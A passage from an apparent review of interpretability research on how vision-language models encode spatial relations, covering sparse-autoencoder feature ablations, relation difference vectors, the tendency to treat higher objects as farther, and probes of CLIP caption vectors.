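|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above | 7 | −15.54 | −15.54 | −0.10 | 341 |
| Across from | 11 | −12.77 | −13.30 | −0.40 | 94 |
| Below | 9 | −11.19 | −11.19 | −0.80 | 277 |
| Under | 7 | Not listed | −10.87 | −0.50 | 589 |
| Left of | 12 | −9.05 | −10.24 | −0.40 | 210 |
| At the right side of | 14 | −10.21 | −10.00 | −0.30 | 480 |
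| Beside | 18 | −7.98 | −7.98 | −0.30 | 188 |
| Above, on top of | 10 | Not listed | −7.92 | −0.10 | 846 |
| At the back of | 23 | Not listed | −5.85 | −0.70 | 94 |

The changes are in percentage points. Removing the "above" feature made LLaVA-More wrong on about 53 more of the 341 captions, while its accuracy on general questions hardly changed. The results for "across from" are less certain because a drop of 13 points on 94 captions is a net change of only 12 or 13 answers.

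The numbers in the main text and the appendix differ by up to about a point. The main text also omits the "under" feature, which has a larger drop than three of the features it lists. These discrepancies are too small to affect the overall result.

A more serious problem is that it is unclear what the control for LLaVA-More measured. Naghashyar and colleagues describe it as the change in accuracy after removing random features from the same layer, which ranges from −2.71 to +1.08 points in their appendix. Batra and colleagues report control figures that are identical to two decimal places for their ten LLaVA-More features, but describe them as the effect of removing the same spatial feature on captions with non-spatial relations, such as "wears" or "made of". Naghashyar and colleagues also say in their February paper that they removed each spatial feature at one layer, while Batra and colleagues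 say in their August paper that they removed it at every layer, yet the accuracy figures in the August paper match those in the earlier appendix.

In a separate test on PaliGemma 2, Batra and colleagues removed ten random features from the same layers as the spatial features, using the same groups of captions. VSR accuracy fell by 0.5 points on average and by 2.0 points at most. Removing the ten main spatial features lowered it by 12.3 points on average, so the effect depends on which features the researchers remove.

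The August results also cover several models, while the first study covered only one. Removing the main spatial features lowered VSR accuracy by an average of 10.1 points in LLaVA-More and 14.6 points in InternVL3.5-2B. The largest single drop was 30.6 points, for a "right side of" feature in PaliGemma 2. On general questions, no removal lowered accuracy by more than 1.5 points.

The team also removed the ten PaliGemma 2 features from an earlier version of that model, which could already take images but had not gone through instruction tuning. Its accuracy fell by only about 3 points on average. This suggests that the model came to rely on these features more during instruction tuning, although accuracy that starts lower also has less room to fall.

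Adding a feature had a weaker effect than removing one. When Batra and colleagues steered the earlier version of PaliGemma 2 with the direction of a single spatial feature, VSR accuracy rose by 2.6 points on average, and using all ten directions raised it by 3.7 points. A more conventional steering direction, the average difference between hidden states for positive and negative captions, raised it by 9.0 points. The SAE features therefore seem to capture only part of what the model needs to judge these captions.

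### Do the features encode the relation?

The ablations are good evidence that LLaVA-More uses these features on spatial captions, but they don't settle whether the features encode spatial relations. The abstract of the version of *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* listed at NeurIPS 2025 mentions only testing "for spatial selectivity". The February 2026 version added the claim that a subset of features "reliably encodes spatial relations".

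A feature could be selective for spatial questions without encoding any spatial relation. Suppose a feature is active whenever the question is about left and right, whether a mug in the image is to the left or right of a plate. The feature would represent the topic of the question, but its activity wouldn't show which side the mug is on. Removing it could still lower accuracy on left-right captions without affecting other questions, because the feature might help the model attend to the positions of objects.

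Comparing the two question sets can't rule this out, because they differ in much more than one relation. The researchers also chose the spatial questions by keyword, so that set can include non-spatial questions such as "How much cake is left?"

Batra and colleagues tested how much each filter contributes by selecting features from PaliGemma 2 in different ways and removing them:

| How the researchers selected the features | Change on VSR | Change on general questions |
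|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| More active on spatial questions | −15.1 | −25.9 |
| More active on spatial questions, and still active with a neutral prompt | −14.6 | −24.4 |
| More active on spatial questions, and changed by multimodal training | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| All of these filters | −12.3 | −0.1 |

Comparing firing frequencies alone picked out features that the model depends on for all kinds of questions. Adding the neutral prompt barely helped unless the researchers also required that multimodal training had changed the feature. With all the filters, the damage was largely limited to spatial captions. This supports using the method to find features with a specific effect, but the features could still have that effect because they represent the topic.

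The most direct evidence comes from another test on PaliGemma 2, in which Batra and colleagues kept the text the same and changed the image. If a feature encodes a relation in the photograph, its activity should depend heavily on the photograph. The average activity of the spatial features fell by only 8.3% with a plain grey image, 7.2% with a different photograph and 13.2% with random noise. By comparison, features for reading text in images lost 36.8% of their activity with the grey image.

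Batra and colleagues take these results to confirm that the features are grounded in the image. The activity does depend on the image to some extent, but more than 90% of it remained when there was no scene to describe, so most of it seems to come from the text. They point out that a different photograph may contain some of the same relations, which could explain why the drop was small with a different photograph, but not why it was also small with a grey image. An average could still hide a useful signal, since a feature might be active on all left-right questions and slightly more active when the answer is "left". The published averages do not show whether this happens.

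The ablation tests may also overstate how much the features matter in general. The researchers tested each feature on the VSR examples where it was most active, which is where removing it is likely to matter most. A random feature is usually much less active on those examples, so it makes a weak comparison. A better one would be a non-spatial feature that is just as active on the same captions. It would also help to test features on the wrong axis, for example by removing the "above" feature and measuring accuracy on left-right captions. Some labels are also doubtful, since one of the ten main "spatial" features in PaliGemma 2 is labeled "consists of", although the researchers gave "made of" and "part of" as examples of non-spatial relations.

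Removing the "above" feature had the largest effect in LLaVA-More, but this result calls for particular caution. Liao and colleagues found that across fourteen VLMs, answers about above and below mostly reflected a default instead of the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 68.6% with an unrelated photograph and 69.8% with the right one, when "above" and "below" questions were weighted equally. It was right on about 99% of the questions whose answer was "above" and 40% of those whose answer was "below". If LLaVA-More has a similar default, removing the "above" feature could lower accuracy by disturbing that default, without affecting any information the model had taken from the image.

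A cleaner test would be to ask the model "Is the mug to the left of the plate?" about a photograph and its mirror image. A feature that encodes "left of" should be more active for the original, where the mug is on the left, while a feature that represents the question's topic should be about equally active for both. Neither paper reports this test or a location swap, so there is no direct evidence that the "left of" feature follows the true relation. Naghashyar and colleagues wrote that fully establishing causality would take more detailed ablation and steering studies.

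Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, studied a different relation and changed only an object's location. Zhou made 355 pairs of construction-site images in which the same worker stands near an excavator in one image and far from it in the other. Zhou then trained SAEs on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and looked for a feature that distinguished near images from far ones. Zhou measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen near image scores higher than a randomly chosen far one, so guessing gives 0.5.

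The best single feature for the relation scored 0.548, barely above chance. A linear probe on the same layer, which can combine all the numbers in the hidden state, scored 0.82. Single features were much better at detecting the objects, scoring 0.857 for the worker and 0.826 for the excavator. Zhou concludes that the model represents the relation through a combination of many features, not a single one. If left-right relations work the same way, a search for individual "left of" features would find some associated with the relation but miss most of the information about it.

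This result has limits too. Near and far may work differently from left and right. Zhou's SAEs also left 16 to 20% of the variation in the hidden states unexplained, and the relation might be encoded in that part. The linear probe's score fell to 0.52 on unedited photographs, so the probe may have relied partly on something specific to the edited scenes.

How researchers train the SAE can also matter. When Batra and colleagues trained one on LLaVA-More from a random start, the ten features with the highest odds ratios were all in layer 5 and were active on every VSR example. Removing them raised accuracy by an average of only 0.2 points, whereas removing the features found by starting from Llama's SAEs lowered it by 10.1 points. Researchers using one SAE can therefore miss features that they would find with another in the same model.

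## Swapping the two objects in a question to find relation directions

Swapping the target and reference objects in a question is a more controlled comparison than switching from general questions to spatial ones. In May 2026, Cheolhong Min and colleagues used such swaps in *Why Far Looks Up* to look for directions that represent left-right, above-below and near-far relations inside VLMs. The near-far direction was the least consistent of the three and overlapped with the above-below direction.

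### From two questions to a difference vector

Min and colleagues used images from EmbSpatial-Bench, a set of indoor scenes with questions about six relations: left, right, above, below, close and far. They asked a model two questions about the same image, such as "Is the mug to the left or right of the plate?" and "Is the plate to the left or right of the mug?" For each question, they recorded the hidden state of the final token at one intermediate layer, then subtracted:

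difference vector = state for the swapped question − state for the original question

Whatever the two states have in common, such as the colour of the table, cancels out. The remainder should include the change of relation and anything else that changes when the objects trade places, such as which name comes last. These other effects depend mostly on the particular objects, so they should partly average out over many images. The researchers then grouped the vectors by relation.

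They built the distance pairs differently because EmbSpatial-Bench's depth questions offer four objects to choose from. They took the correct object as the target and picked one of the other three at random as the reference. They asked whether the target was far or close relative to the reference, then swapped the two objects to complete the pair. The distance scores come from a different kind of question, which could itself lower them.

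### How well the vectors agree

If a model represents distance along one consistent direction, the "far" vectors should all point roughly the same way and the "close" vectors the opposite way. Min and colleagues reversed the "close" vectors and calculated the average cosine similarity between all pairs:

axis coherence = average of cos(vector i, vector j) over all pairs of vectors

The score is 1 if every vector points the same way and about 0 if their directions are unrelated. Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, and the difference vectors were (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) for "far" and (−0.8, 0.6) for "close". Reversing the "close" vector gives (0.8, −0.6). The three pairwise cosines are then 0.6, 0.8 and 0, so the coherence is their mean, 1.4 ÷ 3, or about 0.47.

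A low coherence score can make the vectors seem to agree less than they do. In a large set, the average cosine between a single vector and the shared direction is about the square root of the coherence. A coherence of 0.04 means an average cosine of 0.2, which is weak but well above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions.

### How much "far" resembles "above"

In photographs, distant objects tend to appear higher than near ones. For an object on the floor and a level camera, the geometry is simple:

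distance below the horizon in the image = focal length × camera height ÷ distance to the object

With a camera 1.5 metres above the floor, an object on the floor 2 metres away appears 0.75 focal lengths below the horizon, and one 6 metres away appears 0.25 below it. The nearer object isn't always lower in the image when the two don't share a surface. For example, a lamp hanging close to the camera can appear above a chair at the far end of the room.

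A model that uses height as a substitute for distance might represent "far" and "above" in similar directions. Min and colleagues measured this with a vertical-distance entanglement index, in which each word stands for the average difference vector of that relation:

index = ¼ × [cos(above, far) + cos(below, close) − cos(above, close) − cos(below, far)]

If the four cosines are 0.5, 0.4, −0.4 and −0.5, the index is ¼ × 1.8, or 0.45. A positive index means the two axes overlap in the way perspective would suggest, and zero means they are independent.

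The formula becomes much simpler if opposite relations have exactly opposite vectors, so that below = −above and close = −far. Reversing one vector changes the sign of a cosine, and reversing both leaves it the same. This gives:

cos(below, close) = cos(above, far)

cos(above, close) = cos(below, far) = −cos(above, far)

All four terms then contribute the same amount, and the index is just cos(above, far).

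The cosine between opposite relations was consistently near −1 in these models. The method almost guarantees this result, though Min and colleagues take it as a sign that the models encode opposite relations in opposite directions. Reading a "left" pair in reverse order turns it into a "right" pair with exactly the opposite vector. The two groups will therefore have nearly opposite averages, whatever the vectors represent, unless the benchmark tends to choose different kinds of target for "left" and "right".

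### Distance has the weakest direction

The researchers tested Molmo-7B, NVILA-Lite-2B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B before and after further training on 80,000 to 2 million spatial examples. They also tested RoboRefer-2B, a robotics model built on NVILA-Lite-2B. Its developers trained it on more than 20 million examples, some with depth measurements.

| Model | Distance coherence | Horizontal coherence | Vertical coherence | Entanglement index |
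|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B | 0.075 | 0.143 | 0.228 | 0.279 |
| Molmo-7B + 2 million examples | 0.112 | 0.239 | 0.574 | 0.474 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B | 0.052 | 0.323 | 0.289 | 0.539 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B + 2 million examples | 0.104 | 0.241 | 0.553 | 0.550 |
| RoboRefer-2B | 0.182 | 0.649 | 0.830 | 0.362 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.043 | 0.367 | 0.293 | 0.457 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B + 2 million examples | 0.052 | 0.485 | 0.586 | 0.472 |

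Distance was the least coherent axis in all 16 versions of these models. The much larger Qwen3-VL-235B was also least coherent on distance, with peak scores of about 0.65 for horizontal, 0.63 for vertical and 0.23 for distance. Extra training roughly doubled the vertical coherence of all three smaller models, but the distance coherence of Qwen2.5-VL-3B barely changed.

The index was positive in every version, whereas the horizontal axis was nearly independent of the other two. However, a low index does not mean that a model judges depth well. The original Molmo-7B had the lowest index, but RoboRefer did much better on photographs where height is misleading. With extra training, Molmo's index rose by 0.195 and its accuracy on those photographs rose slightly. Min and colleagues treat distance coherence as the main measure and the index as a supplement.

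### When height and depth disagree

Min and colleagues sorted depth questions into two groups to see whether the overlap affects answers. In "consistent" examples, the farther object appears higher in the image, and in "counter" examples it appears lower. About 81% of the depth questions in EmbSpatial-Bench were consistent, 11% were counter, and the rest were too close to classify. A model could therefore do fairly well on this benchmark just by treating the higher object as the farther one.

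Counter photographs may also be harder for other reasons, such as unusual or partly hidden objects. The researchers therefore built SpatialTunnel, a set of rendered scenes in which two objects sit on the inside surfaces of a square corridor. Each object stays at a fixed depth but can take 16 positions around the walls, floor and ceiling. The resulting 256 arrangements vary how high the objects sit but not which one is farther away. Each arrangement has 12 renderings, for a total of 3,072 images.

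Each image comes with four yes/no questions, such as "Is the cyan cube closer to the camera than the green sphere?" The other three swap the objects, replace "closer" with "farther", or do both. Two of the correct answers are "yes" and two are "no", so always saying "yes" earns no advantage. The score is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, considering only "yes" and "no":

probability of "yes" = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score("yes") − score("no")))

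| Model | EmbSpatial-Bench, consistent | EmbSpatial-Bench, counter | SpatialTunnel, consistent | SpatialTunnel, counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B | 63.5% | 34.9% | 0.565 | 0.487 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B | 49.0% | 27.1% | 0.504 | 0.471 |
| RoboRefer-2B | 87.0% | 59.7% | 0.816 | 0.770 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54.7% | 32.6% | 0.776 | 0.360 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 73.3% | 41.7% | 0.948 | 0.880 |

Guessing would give 25% on EmbSpatial-Bench's four-choice questions and 0.5 on SpatialTunnel. Qwen2.5-VL-3B shows the clearest reliance on height, since it scores well below chance when height is misleading. NVILA-Lite-2B has a small gap on SpatialTunnel only because it scores near chance on everything. Qwen3-VL-235B loses just 0.068 on SpatialTunnel but 32 points on photographs, so height is probably not the only reason it struggles with the counter photographs.

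More spatial training did not reliably fix the problem. With 2 million examples, Qwen2.5-VL-3B improved to 60.9% on consistent photographs but dropped to 24.0% on counter photographs, about the same as guessing. NVILA-Lite-2B improved on both kinds.

Models can use apparent size in the same way. In another version of SpatialTunnel, Min and colleagues made the farther object larger and the nearer one smaller. Molmo-7B trained on 2 million extra examples scored 0.888 when the farther object was smallest, but 0.643 when it was largest. RoboRefer's score fell by only 0.061.

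Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, controlled height and size separately in rendered rooms. Qwen3-VL-8B chose the closer object in 94.4% of scenes when both cues agreed with depth, but in only 42.8% when the closer object was higher and the two objects looked equally large. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B fell from 98.6% to 7.4%. Misleading height lowered accuracy more than misleading size in eight of the eleven models they tested. The drop was smaller in real photographs, where Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 89.2% to 75.0%.

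The newest models still show some of this pattern. Dan tested three of them on 600 photographs from CV-Bench, asking which of two objects was closer to the camera. When the object lower in the frame was the farther one, accuracy was 10 points lower for Claude Opus 5.5, 18 for GPT-5.5 and 22 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Only 88 photographs were of this kind, but they accounted for 60 to 82% of each model's errors. Overall accuracy was still at least 95%. In rendered scenes where pedestals made height misleading, Claude and GPT answered all 16 questions correctly and Gemini answered 15. The models evidently don't apply "higher means farther" as a fixed rule, and their errors may come from photographs in which it is hard to see what the objects are standing on.

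Height in the image is also often a reasonable cue to distance. On the CV-Bench depth questions with a clear height difference, Cui, Yang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers agreed with "higher means farther" 84.9% of the time, exactly the same rate as the correct answers. So this model doesn't follow the cue too often, but it has trouble recognising when the cue is wrong.

### Changing height inside the model

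The overlap between the two axes is only a correlation, because Min and colleagues compared difference vectors without adding them back to see whether answers changed. Kang and colleagues did test such a change, using their directions for object location. When they steered LLaVA-1.5-7B towards a higher location, "above" became more likely and "below" less likely, as expected. But "front" also became more likely and "behind" less likely, so a change meant to affect only height also affected answers about depth.

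The direction of this effect is puzzling, because if higher means farther, raising an object should make "behind" more likely, not "front". Kang and colleagues also compared the models' representations of the four words, but this doesn't explain it, because their text pairs "above" with "behind" and the figure caption pairs it with "front". The experiment shows that height and depth are connected in LLaVA-1.5-7B, but not that the model uses the usual perspective rule. The model may have the connection backwards. Liao and colleagues found a similar problem in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where depth information pushed front-back answers the wrong way.

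Cui, Yang and colleagues intervened earlier, in the vision encoder. They mirrored the patches' vertical position codes without changing any pixels, so that a patch near the top had the code of one near the bottom. This changed 43.9% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's depth answers on a held-out half of the CV-Bench questions, while mirroring the horizontal codes changed 19.7%. The vertical change altered 51.0% of the answers that had followed "higher means farther" and 17.2% of those that had gone against it.

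Mirroring the rows vertically had about the same effect as rearranging them in other ways. After the mirror, 95.2% of the changed answers named the higher object as closer, compared with 94.0% after the other rearrangements. Qwen2.5-VL-7B therefore needs intact height codes to use height as a depth cue, but the experiment does not show that reversing the codes reverses its depth judgments. The split between answers that followed the cue and those that didn't also did not appear on EmbSpatial-Bench.

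### Relation or answer word?

Min and colleagues take their difference vectors to represent spatial relations that the model has worked out from the image, but the vectors might instead represent the word the model is about to output. They come from the final token, where the model prepares its reply, and swapping the objects changes the correct reply from "left" to "right".

Suppose the vectors contained nothing consistent apart from the answer. When a model got both questions right, the vector would point one way, and when it got both wrong, the vector would point the opposite way. When it gave the same answer twice, the vector would have no consistent direction. In a large, balanced set of pairs, this would give:

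coherence ≈ (2 × accuracy − 1)²

A model with 60% accuracy would score 0.04, and one with 95% accuracy would score 0.81. These are close to the lowest and highest coherence scores in the table, even though this imaginary model has no direction for the relation beyond its answer. Real difference vectors also contain other information, so the formula is only an illustration. Still, low coherence for distance could just mean that the models often answer distance questions wrongly.

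A strong bias towards one answer can also lower a model's distance coherence, even if the model has located both objects correctly, because it will often repeat that answer after the objects are swapped. *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs* (2026) found that BLIP2, Phi3 and GPT-4.1-mini favour "near", while Qwen2-VL and PaliGemma 2 favour "far".

In *Why Far Looks Up*, Min and colleagues compared distance coherence on SpatialTunnel with accuracy on counter photographs across model versions. The correlation was 0.759 for EmbSpatial-Bench and 0.804 for CV-Bench. They conclude that coherence captures something that carries over from synthetic scenes to photographs. But if coherence largely reflects correct answers, the result may only mean that models that answer depth questions better in the tunnel also answer them better on photographs. Most of the versions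 also come from the same three original models, so they are not independent tests.

Zou and Marttinen tested the final token more directly. They asked models which of two objects was closer, with the objects labelled A and B in random order, and trained linear probes on the final token's hidden state. On rendered scenes, a probe for the correct letter reached 91.3% accuracy in Qwen3-VL-8B and 85.3% in a LLaVA-OneVision model, and accuracy rose sharply around the middle layers. A probe for which object was closer stayed near chance. This suggests that the final token represents the correct option more readily than it represents which object is closer. However, the second probe had a harder task, because the order of the options did not indicate which object the researchers had numbered first.

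The final token contains more than the model's own answer. Dan trained a probe on this token to judge whether statements about three-dimensional scenes were true. On statements where the flat picture was misleading, the probe was right 65.8% of the time, compared with 51.0% for Qwen3-VL-4B's replies. But a classifier given only measurements from the picture did about as well, at 65.2%, so the extra information need not be a relation the model has worked out.

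Min and colleagues partly addressed the problem by looking for layers where coherence was near its peak and the index was stable. They avoided the last few layers because these tend to specialise in predicting the next word. They chose layer 23 of 32 for Molmo-7B, 20 of 28 for NVILA-Lite-2B, 28 of 36 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 87 of 94 for Qwen3-VL-235B.

This precaution may not be enough, because a model can compute its answer well before its last few layers. In the patching experiment by Cui, Prakash and colleagues, the last token of Qwen2-VL-7B carried the answer from layer 23 of 28. The layers for the three smaller models are 71 to 78% of the way through, roughly where that token still held a position. The layer for Qwen3-VL-235B is 93% of the way through, where the last token seems more likely to carry an answer. This comparison is rough because the models and questions were different.

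The researchers also checked whether other layers would rank the models differently. They drew alternative layers at random 1,000 times, and the resulting rankings by distance coherence had a correlation of 0.928 with the original. However, they drew only from layers where coherence was near its peak. If coherence peaks because the answer has formed, all of these layers would have the same problem. The index seems more sensitive to the choice of layer. For RoboRefer, it is about 0.25 across layers 17 to 26 in the appendix, but 0.362 at layer 20 in the main result.

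A better test would separate the relation from the next word. Researchers could offer "A: left, B: right" in half of the questions and "A: right, B: left" in the other half, and ask for only the letter. Vectors with the same relation should still point in similar directions if they represent the relation, whereas those with the same answer letter should do so if they represent the answer. Researchers could also ask the model to reason first, as Wang and Xu did in some of their prompts, so that the next word is no longer "left" or "right".

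## Changing the relation word in a caption

When a model is about to answer "left" or "right", its final token may represent that word instead of the spatial relation. The text encoder in a CLIP-style model avoids this problem because it turns a caption into a vector and never produces a reply. In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, Garg and Shani (2026) changed one relation word at a time in captions and tested whether the vector changed to match. They conclude that most of the information about the relation is lost when the encoder summarises the caption. Some of it is lost, but their main test overstates how much.

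### Editing one relation

Garg and Shani built the CASP-VL dataset from Visual Genome, a collection of 108,077 photographs in which people labelled the objects, their attributes and the relations between them. The labels for each photograph form a scene graph, with objects as points and relations as links. For most photographs, the researchers took five relations from the graph and wrote each as a sentence, such as "A cup is on a table." They then changed one relation in the graph, for example from "on" to "beneath", and rewrote the caption to match. CASP-VL has 1,491 of these relation edits, across 16 relations. For comparison, it also has 2,400 edits that change an object's colour, across 12 colours.

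The main model was CLIP ViT-B/32. Its text encoder computes a hidden state for every token, but only the state at the end of the caption is used to compare the caption with images. This caption vector barely changed when a relation was edited. The average cosine similarity between the original and edited captions was 0.992 for relation edits, an angle of about 7 degrees, and 0.943 for colour edits, about 19 degrees. Part of this difference may come from the edits themselves, because 19% of the colour edits changed more than one sentence.

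A small movement can still carry information, so Garg and Shani trained a linear probe to name the relation from the vectors of original captions. They then gave it edited captions of photographs it had not seen in training. Their score, called EICS (Evaluation-Invariant Concept Stability), is:

EICS = share of edited captions for which the probe names the new relation − 1 ÷ number of relations

With 16 relations, guessing is right 6.25% of the time, so CLIP's score of +0.070 means that the probe identified the new relation in about 13% of cases. The same kind of probe, given only word counts, scored +0.372, or about 43% accuracy. For colours, CLIP scored +0.312 and word counts +0.332, so the caption vector was nearly as informative as the word counts.

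The table shows the scores converted to plain accuracy. The results for single sentences and human-written phrases come from one train-test split, and the others are averages over five splits.

| Captions | What the probe received | New colour named | New relation named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to five sentences | CLIP's caption vector | 40% | 13% |
| Up to five sentences | Average of all token states | 39% | 16% |
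| Up to five sentences | State at the edited word | 100% | 99% |
| Up to five sentences | Word counts | 42% | 43% |
| Edited sentence only | CLIP's caption vector | 85% | 55% |
| Edited sentence only | Word counts | 87% | 100% |
| Human-written phrase | CLIP's caption vector | 97% | 35% |
| Human-written phrase | Word counts | 100% | 100% |

### How much of the relation is lost?

Word counts reach only 43% on the long captions because these usually contain several relations and nothing in the text marks the one that the researchers edited. The probe therefore has to pick out the right relation as well as identify it. With CLIP's vectors, it identified the relation in only 24% of the original captions, compared with 63% for word counts. Since the probe already had trouble before the edit, its low score afterward isn't mainly due to the vector failing to follow the change.

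The probe may often have relied on the objects when it predicted the original relation correctly. In one test set, it predicted the correct relation for 50 of 242 original captions. After the edit, it predicted the new relation for 4 of those 50 and still predicted the old one for 35. A probe can learn that cups are usually on tables, and the words "cup" and "table" stay the same when "on" becomes "beneath".

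Cutting each caption down to the edited sentence removes most of the ambiguity and raises CLIP's score to +0.487. That is 52% of the word-count score, compared with 98% for colours, so the loss is still substantial by this fairer estimate. The percentage is lower for human-written phrases, at 31%, so the result does not depend on the artificial style of the sentences.

Some of the remaining loss may come from failing to distinguish near-synonyms, which hardly matters. The 16 relations include "above" and "over" as separate answers, as well as "below", "beneath" and "under". When Garg and Shani merged near-synonyms, CLIP's score on the long captions rose from +0.066 to +0.227, while the word-count score rose only from +0.359 to +0.375. This raised CLIP's score from 18% to 60% of the word-count score. An encoder that gives "beneath" and "under" similar vectors preserves their shared meaning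 but makes the two words harder to tell apart, whereas a word count always keeps them separate. Testing single sentences with synonyms merged would better show how much spatial meaning is missing.

The near-perfect result at the relation word's own token is weak evidence that the encoder represents spatial relations. The hidden state at "beneath" starts out as the vector for that word, and each layer adds to it, so a probe can identify the word even if the encoder hasn't related any objects to each other. Garg and Shani make the same point. The result does show that the encoder receives the word and that the information is lost when the encoder builds the summary.

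An earlier experiment suggests that this loss is avoidable. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, trained a language model to rebuild captions from their vectors. For captions like "a cat to the left of a dog", it recovered the exact wording 6.2% of the time from CLIP ViT-B/32 and 17.8% from the larger ViT-L/14. Exact wording is a strict standard, and even for "a cat and a dog" the rates were only 13.4% and 48.4%. But a version of ViT-B/32 further trained on captions in the wrong word order reached 36.2% on the left-right captions, with a vector of the same size. An encoder built for the purpose averaged 92.9% across many types of caption, also using a single, larger vector. CLIP's training thus seems to matter more than the use of a single vector.

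Garg and Shani edited the captions but not the images, so their scores measure how a text encoder responds to a new description, not how a model responds to a new scene. They also compared some captions with their photographs. CLIP scored the original caption above the edited one in only 34% of cases after a relation edit, compared with 61.6% after a colour edit. If CLIP ignored the relation, the figure should be near 50%, so the much lower result suggests that some replacement words raise the similarity score whatever the photograph shows.

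CLIP did better on SugarCrepe, a benchmark where the wrong caption can replace any kind of relation. It chose the right caption 69.3% of the time, while models given only the text score at most 50%. Garg and Shani take this to mean that such benchmarks can hide a weak representation. The score also means that the caption vector keeps some information about relations that helps with matching, which seems inconsistent with the word "destroy".

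### SigLIP and LLaVA

SigLIP, a CLIP-style model with a different training objective, scored even lower than CLIP on relations, at +0.038, or about 10% correct. Its caption vectors moved about twice as far from the originals as CLIP's did (a cosine distance of 0.016 against 0.008), but the larger movement did not make the new relation easier to read.

Garg and Shani gave LLaVA-1.5-7B, which generates text, a caption with a blank grey image and probed the last token of the prompt. The scores were +0.115 for relations and +0.143 for colours, or about 18% and 23% correct. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and the researchers do not claim a gap between colour and space for this model.

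The LLaVA result is also weak evidence of a loss. The prompt contained no question, so there was no particular reason for the last token to encode the relation. CLIP has only the caption vector to compare with an image, but LLaVA can attend to any earlier token as it generates its reply. The probe still scored at least +0.86 at the edited word's token, so the relation word was still available to later computation.

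### Does the vector record which object is where?

A caption's vector could encode the word "on" without encoding which object is on the other. To test this, Garg and Shani wrote 1,280 single-sentence captions and swapped the two objects in each, turning "cat on mat" into "mat on cat". A probe then classified captions as original or swapped. It was right 57.4% of the time with CLIP's caption vectors, compared with 50% for word counts, which don't change when the objects are swapped.

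They describe 57.4% as an upper bound on how well CLIP encodes the order of the objects, since the probe may just detect that cups on tables are more plausible than tables on cups. But the test could also miss information about order, because nothing about "a cat is left of a dog" marks it as the original and "a dog is left of a cat" as the swapped version. Even if the vector recorded the order perfectly, the probe could do no better than chance on such a pair. Training the probe to identify which object is the target would be a better test.

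Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested whether CLIP's vectors encode which colour belongs to which object. They used a separate probe for each object to predict its colour from the vector for a caption, such as "red cube and blue sphere", or for an image of a simple rendered scene. With CLIP ViT-L/14, the probes were right almost 100% of the time from caption vectors and 96% of the time from image vectors. But when CLIP had to choose between an image's correct caption and one with the colours swapped, it was right only 56% of the time, close to chance.

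Comparing the probes with chance somewhat overstates their performance. The researchers also trained a text encoder only to list the colours in a caption, without linking them to objects, and the probes still reached 85% on its vectors. The remaining 15 points are better evidence that CLIP links each colour to its object.

If the image and caption vectors both hold the links but in different formats, a simple conversion should improve the matching. Koishigarina and colleagues trained a single matrix to convert caption vectors and left CLIP unchanged. On ARO, a benchmark of captions with rearranged words, accuracy on relations rose from 63% to 82%. Some of that gain may come from rejecting implausible captions. On a separate spatial test, the matrix did only as well as ordinary CLIP until its training included spatial examples, so the result for colours may not extend to left and right.

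### Small models that learn left and right

The small models in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models* learned left and right, though only in very simple scenes. Each image is a row of ten pixels, and an object is a number in one of them. The captions have the form "17 is on the left of 19". In a typical experiment, the training images showed 20 kinds of object on their own but only 15 of them in pairs. The researchers then tested pairs made from the other five. Adding kinds of object improved accuracy on these unseen pairs much more than adding arrangements of the same objects.

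To find out how this works, the researchers reduced the vision encoder to one attention layer with four heads. A special class token collects information from the pixels and becomes the image's vector. Each head gives every pixel a score, and the class token takes in more from pixels with higher scores. The score of an object has two main parts:

score = part from the object's identity + part from its position

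In a head that favours the right, the position part rises steadily from the left end of the row to the right. This is the horizontal attention gradient. Other heads have the opposite gradient and favour the left.

A gradient is only useful if it outweighs the effect of identity. Let T be the advantage that object 19 has over object 17 because of its identity, and P the advantage of the right-hand position. The right-hand object's lead is then:

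- T + P when 19 is on the right
- P − T when 17 is on the right

The head favours the right in both cases only if P is larger than the size of T. With T = 1 and P = 2, the leads are 3 and 1. With T = 1 and P = 0.5, they are 1.5 and −0.5, so the head favours object 19 on either side and carries no consistent information about sides. T is unpredictable for unseen pairs, so P has to be large. This may be why training on many kinds of object helps.

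When the researchers removed the main source of the gradient from a trained model, accuracy on unseen pairs fell from 82% to 55%. Removing all the position terms from the attention scores lowered it to 50%. The model could still identify the two objects, but not which was on the left. A single vision head did not seem to be enough, since models with only one stayed at about 50% or lower. In the two-head models that worked, each head favoured a different side.

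Adding a second relation word made the task harder. When captions used only "left of", the text encoder only had to record which object came first. Once "right of" was added, "17 is on the left of 19" and "19 is on the right of 17" had to match the same image. A text encoder with one layer failed at this, while one with two layers reached 92%. This is probably because changing the relation word reverses the meaning of the word order. In a single attention layer, the relation word cannot change how much more weight the first object gets than the second, so the encoder needs another layer to combine the relation word with the word order.

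The same gradient appeared with four-by-four-pixel images, where accuracy on unseen pairs was 98%, and in a small model that generated captions, which reached 94%. The scenes are tiny and clean, and most of the analysis covers models without the MLP layers that real encoders have. The results show that the CLIP objective can teach a model left and right, but not that CLIP itself uses this mechanism.

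### Does CLIP's geometry rule out spatial relations?

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that the problem comes from how CLIP represents images and captions, not just from how it is trained. CLIP represents each image and caption as a vector of length 1 and compares the vectors by cosine similarity. The researchers claim to prove that no space of this kind can correctly represent both the objects in a scene and their spatial relations.

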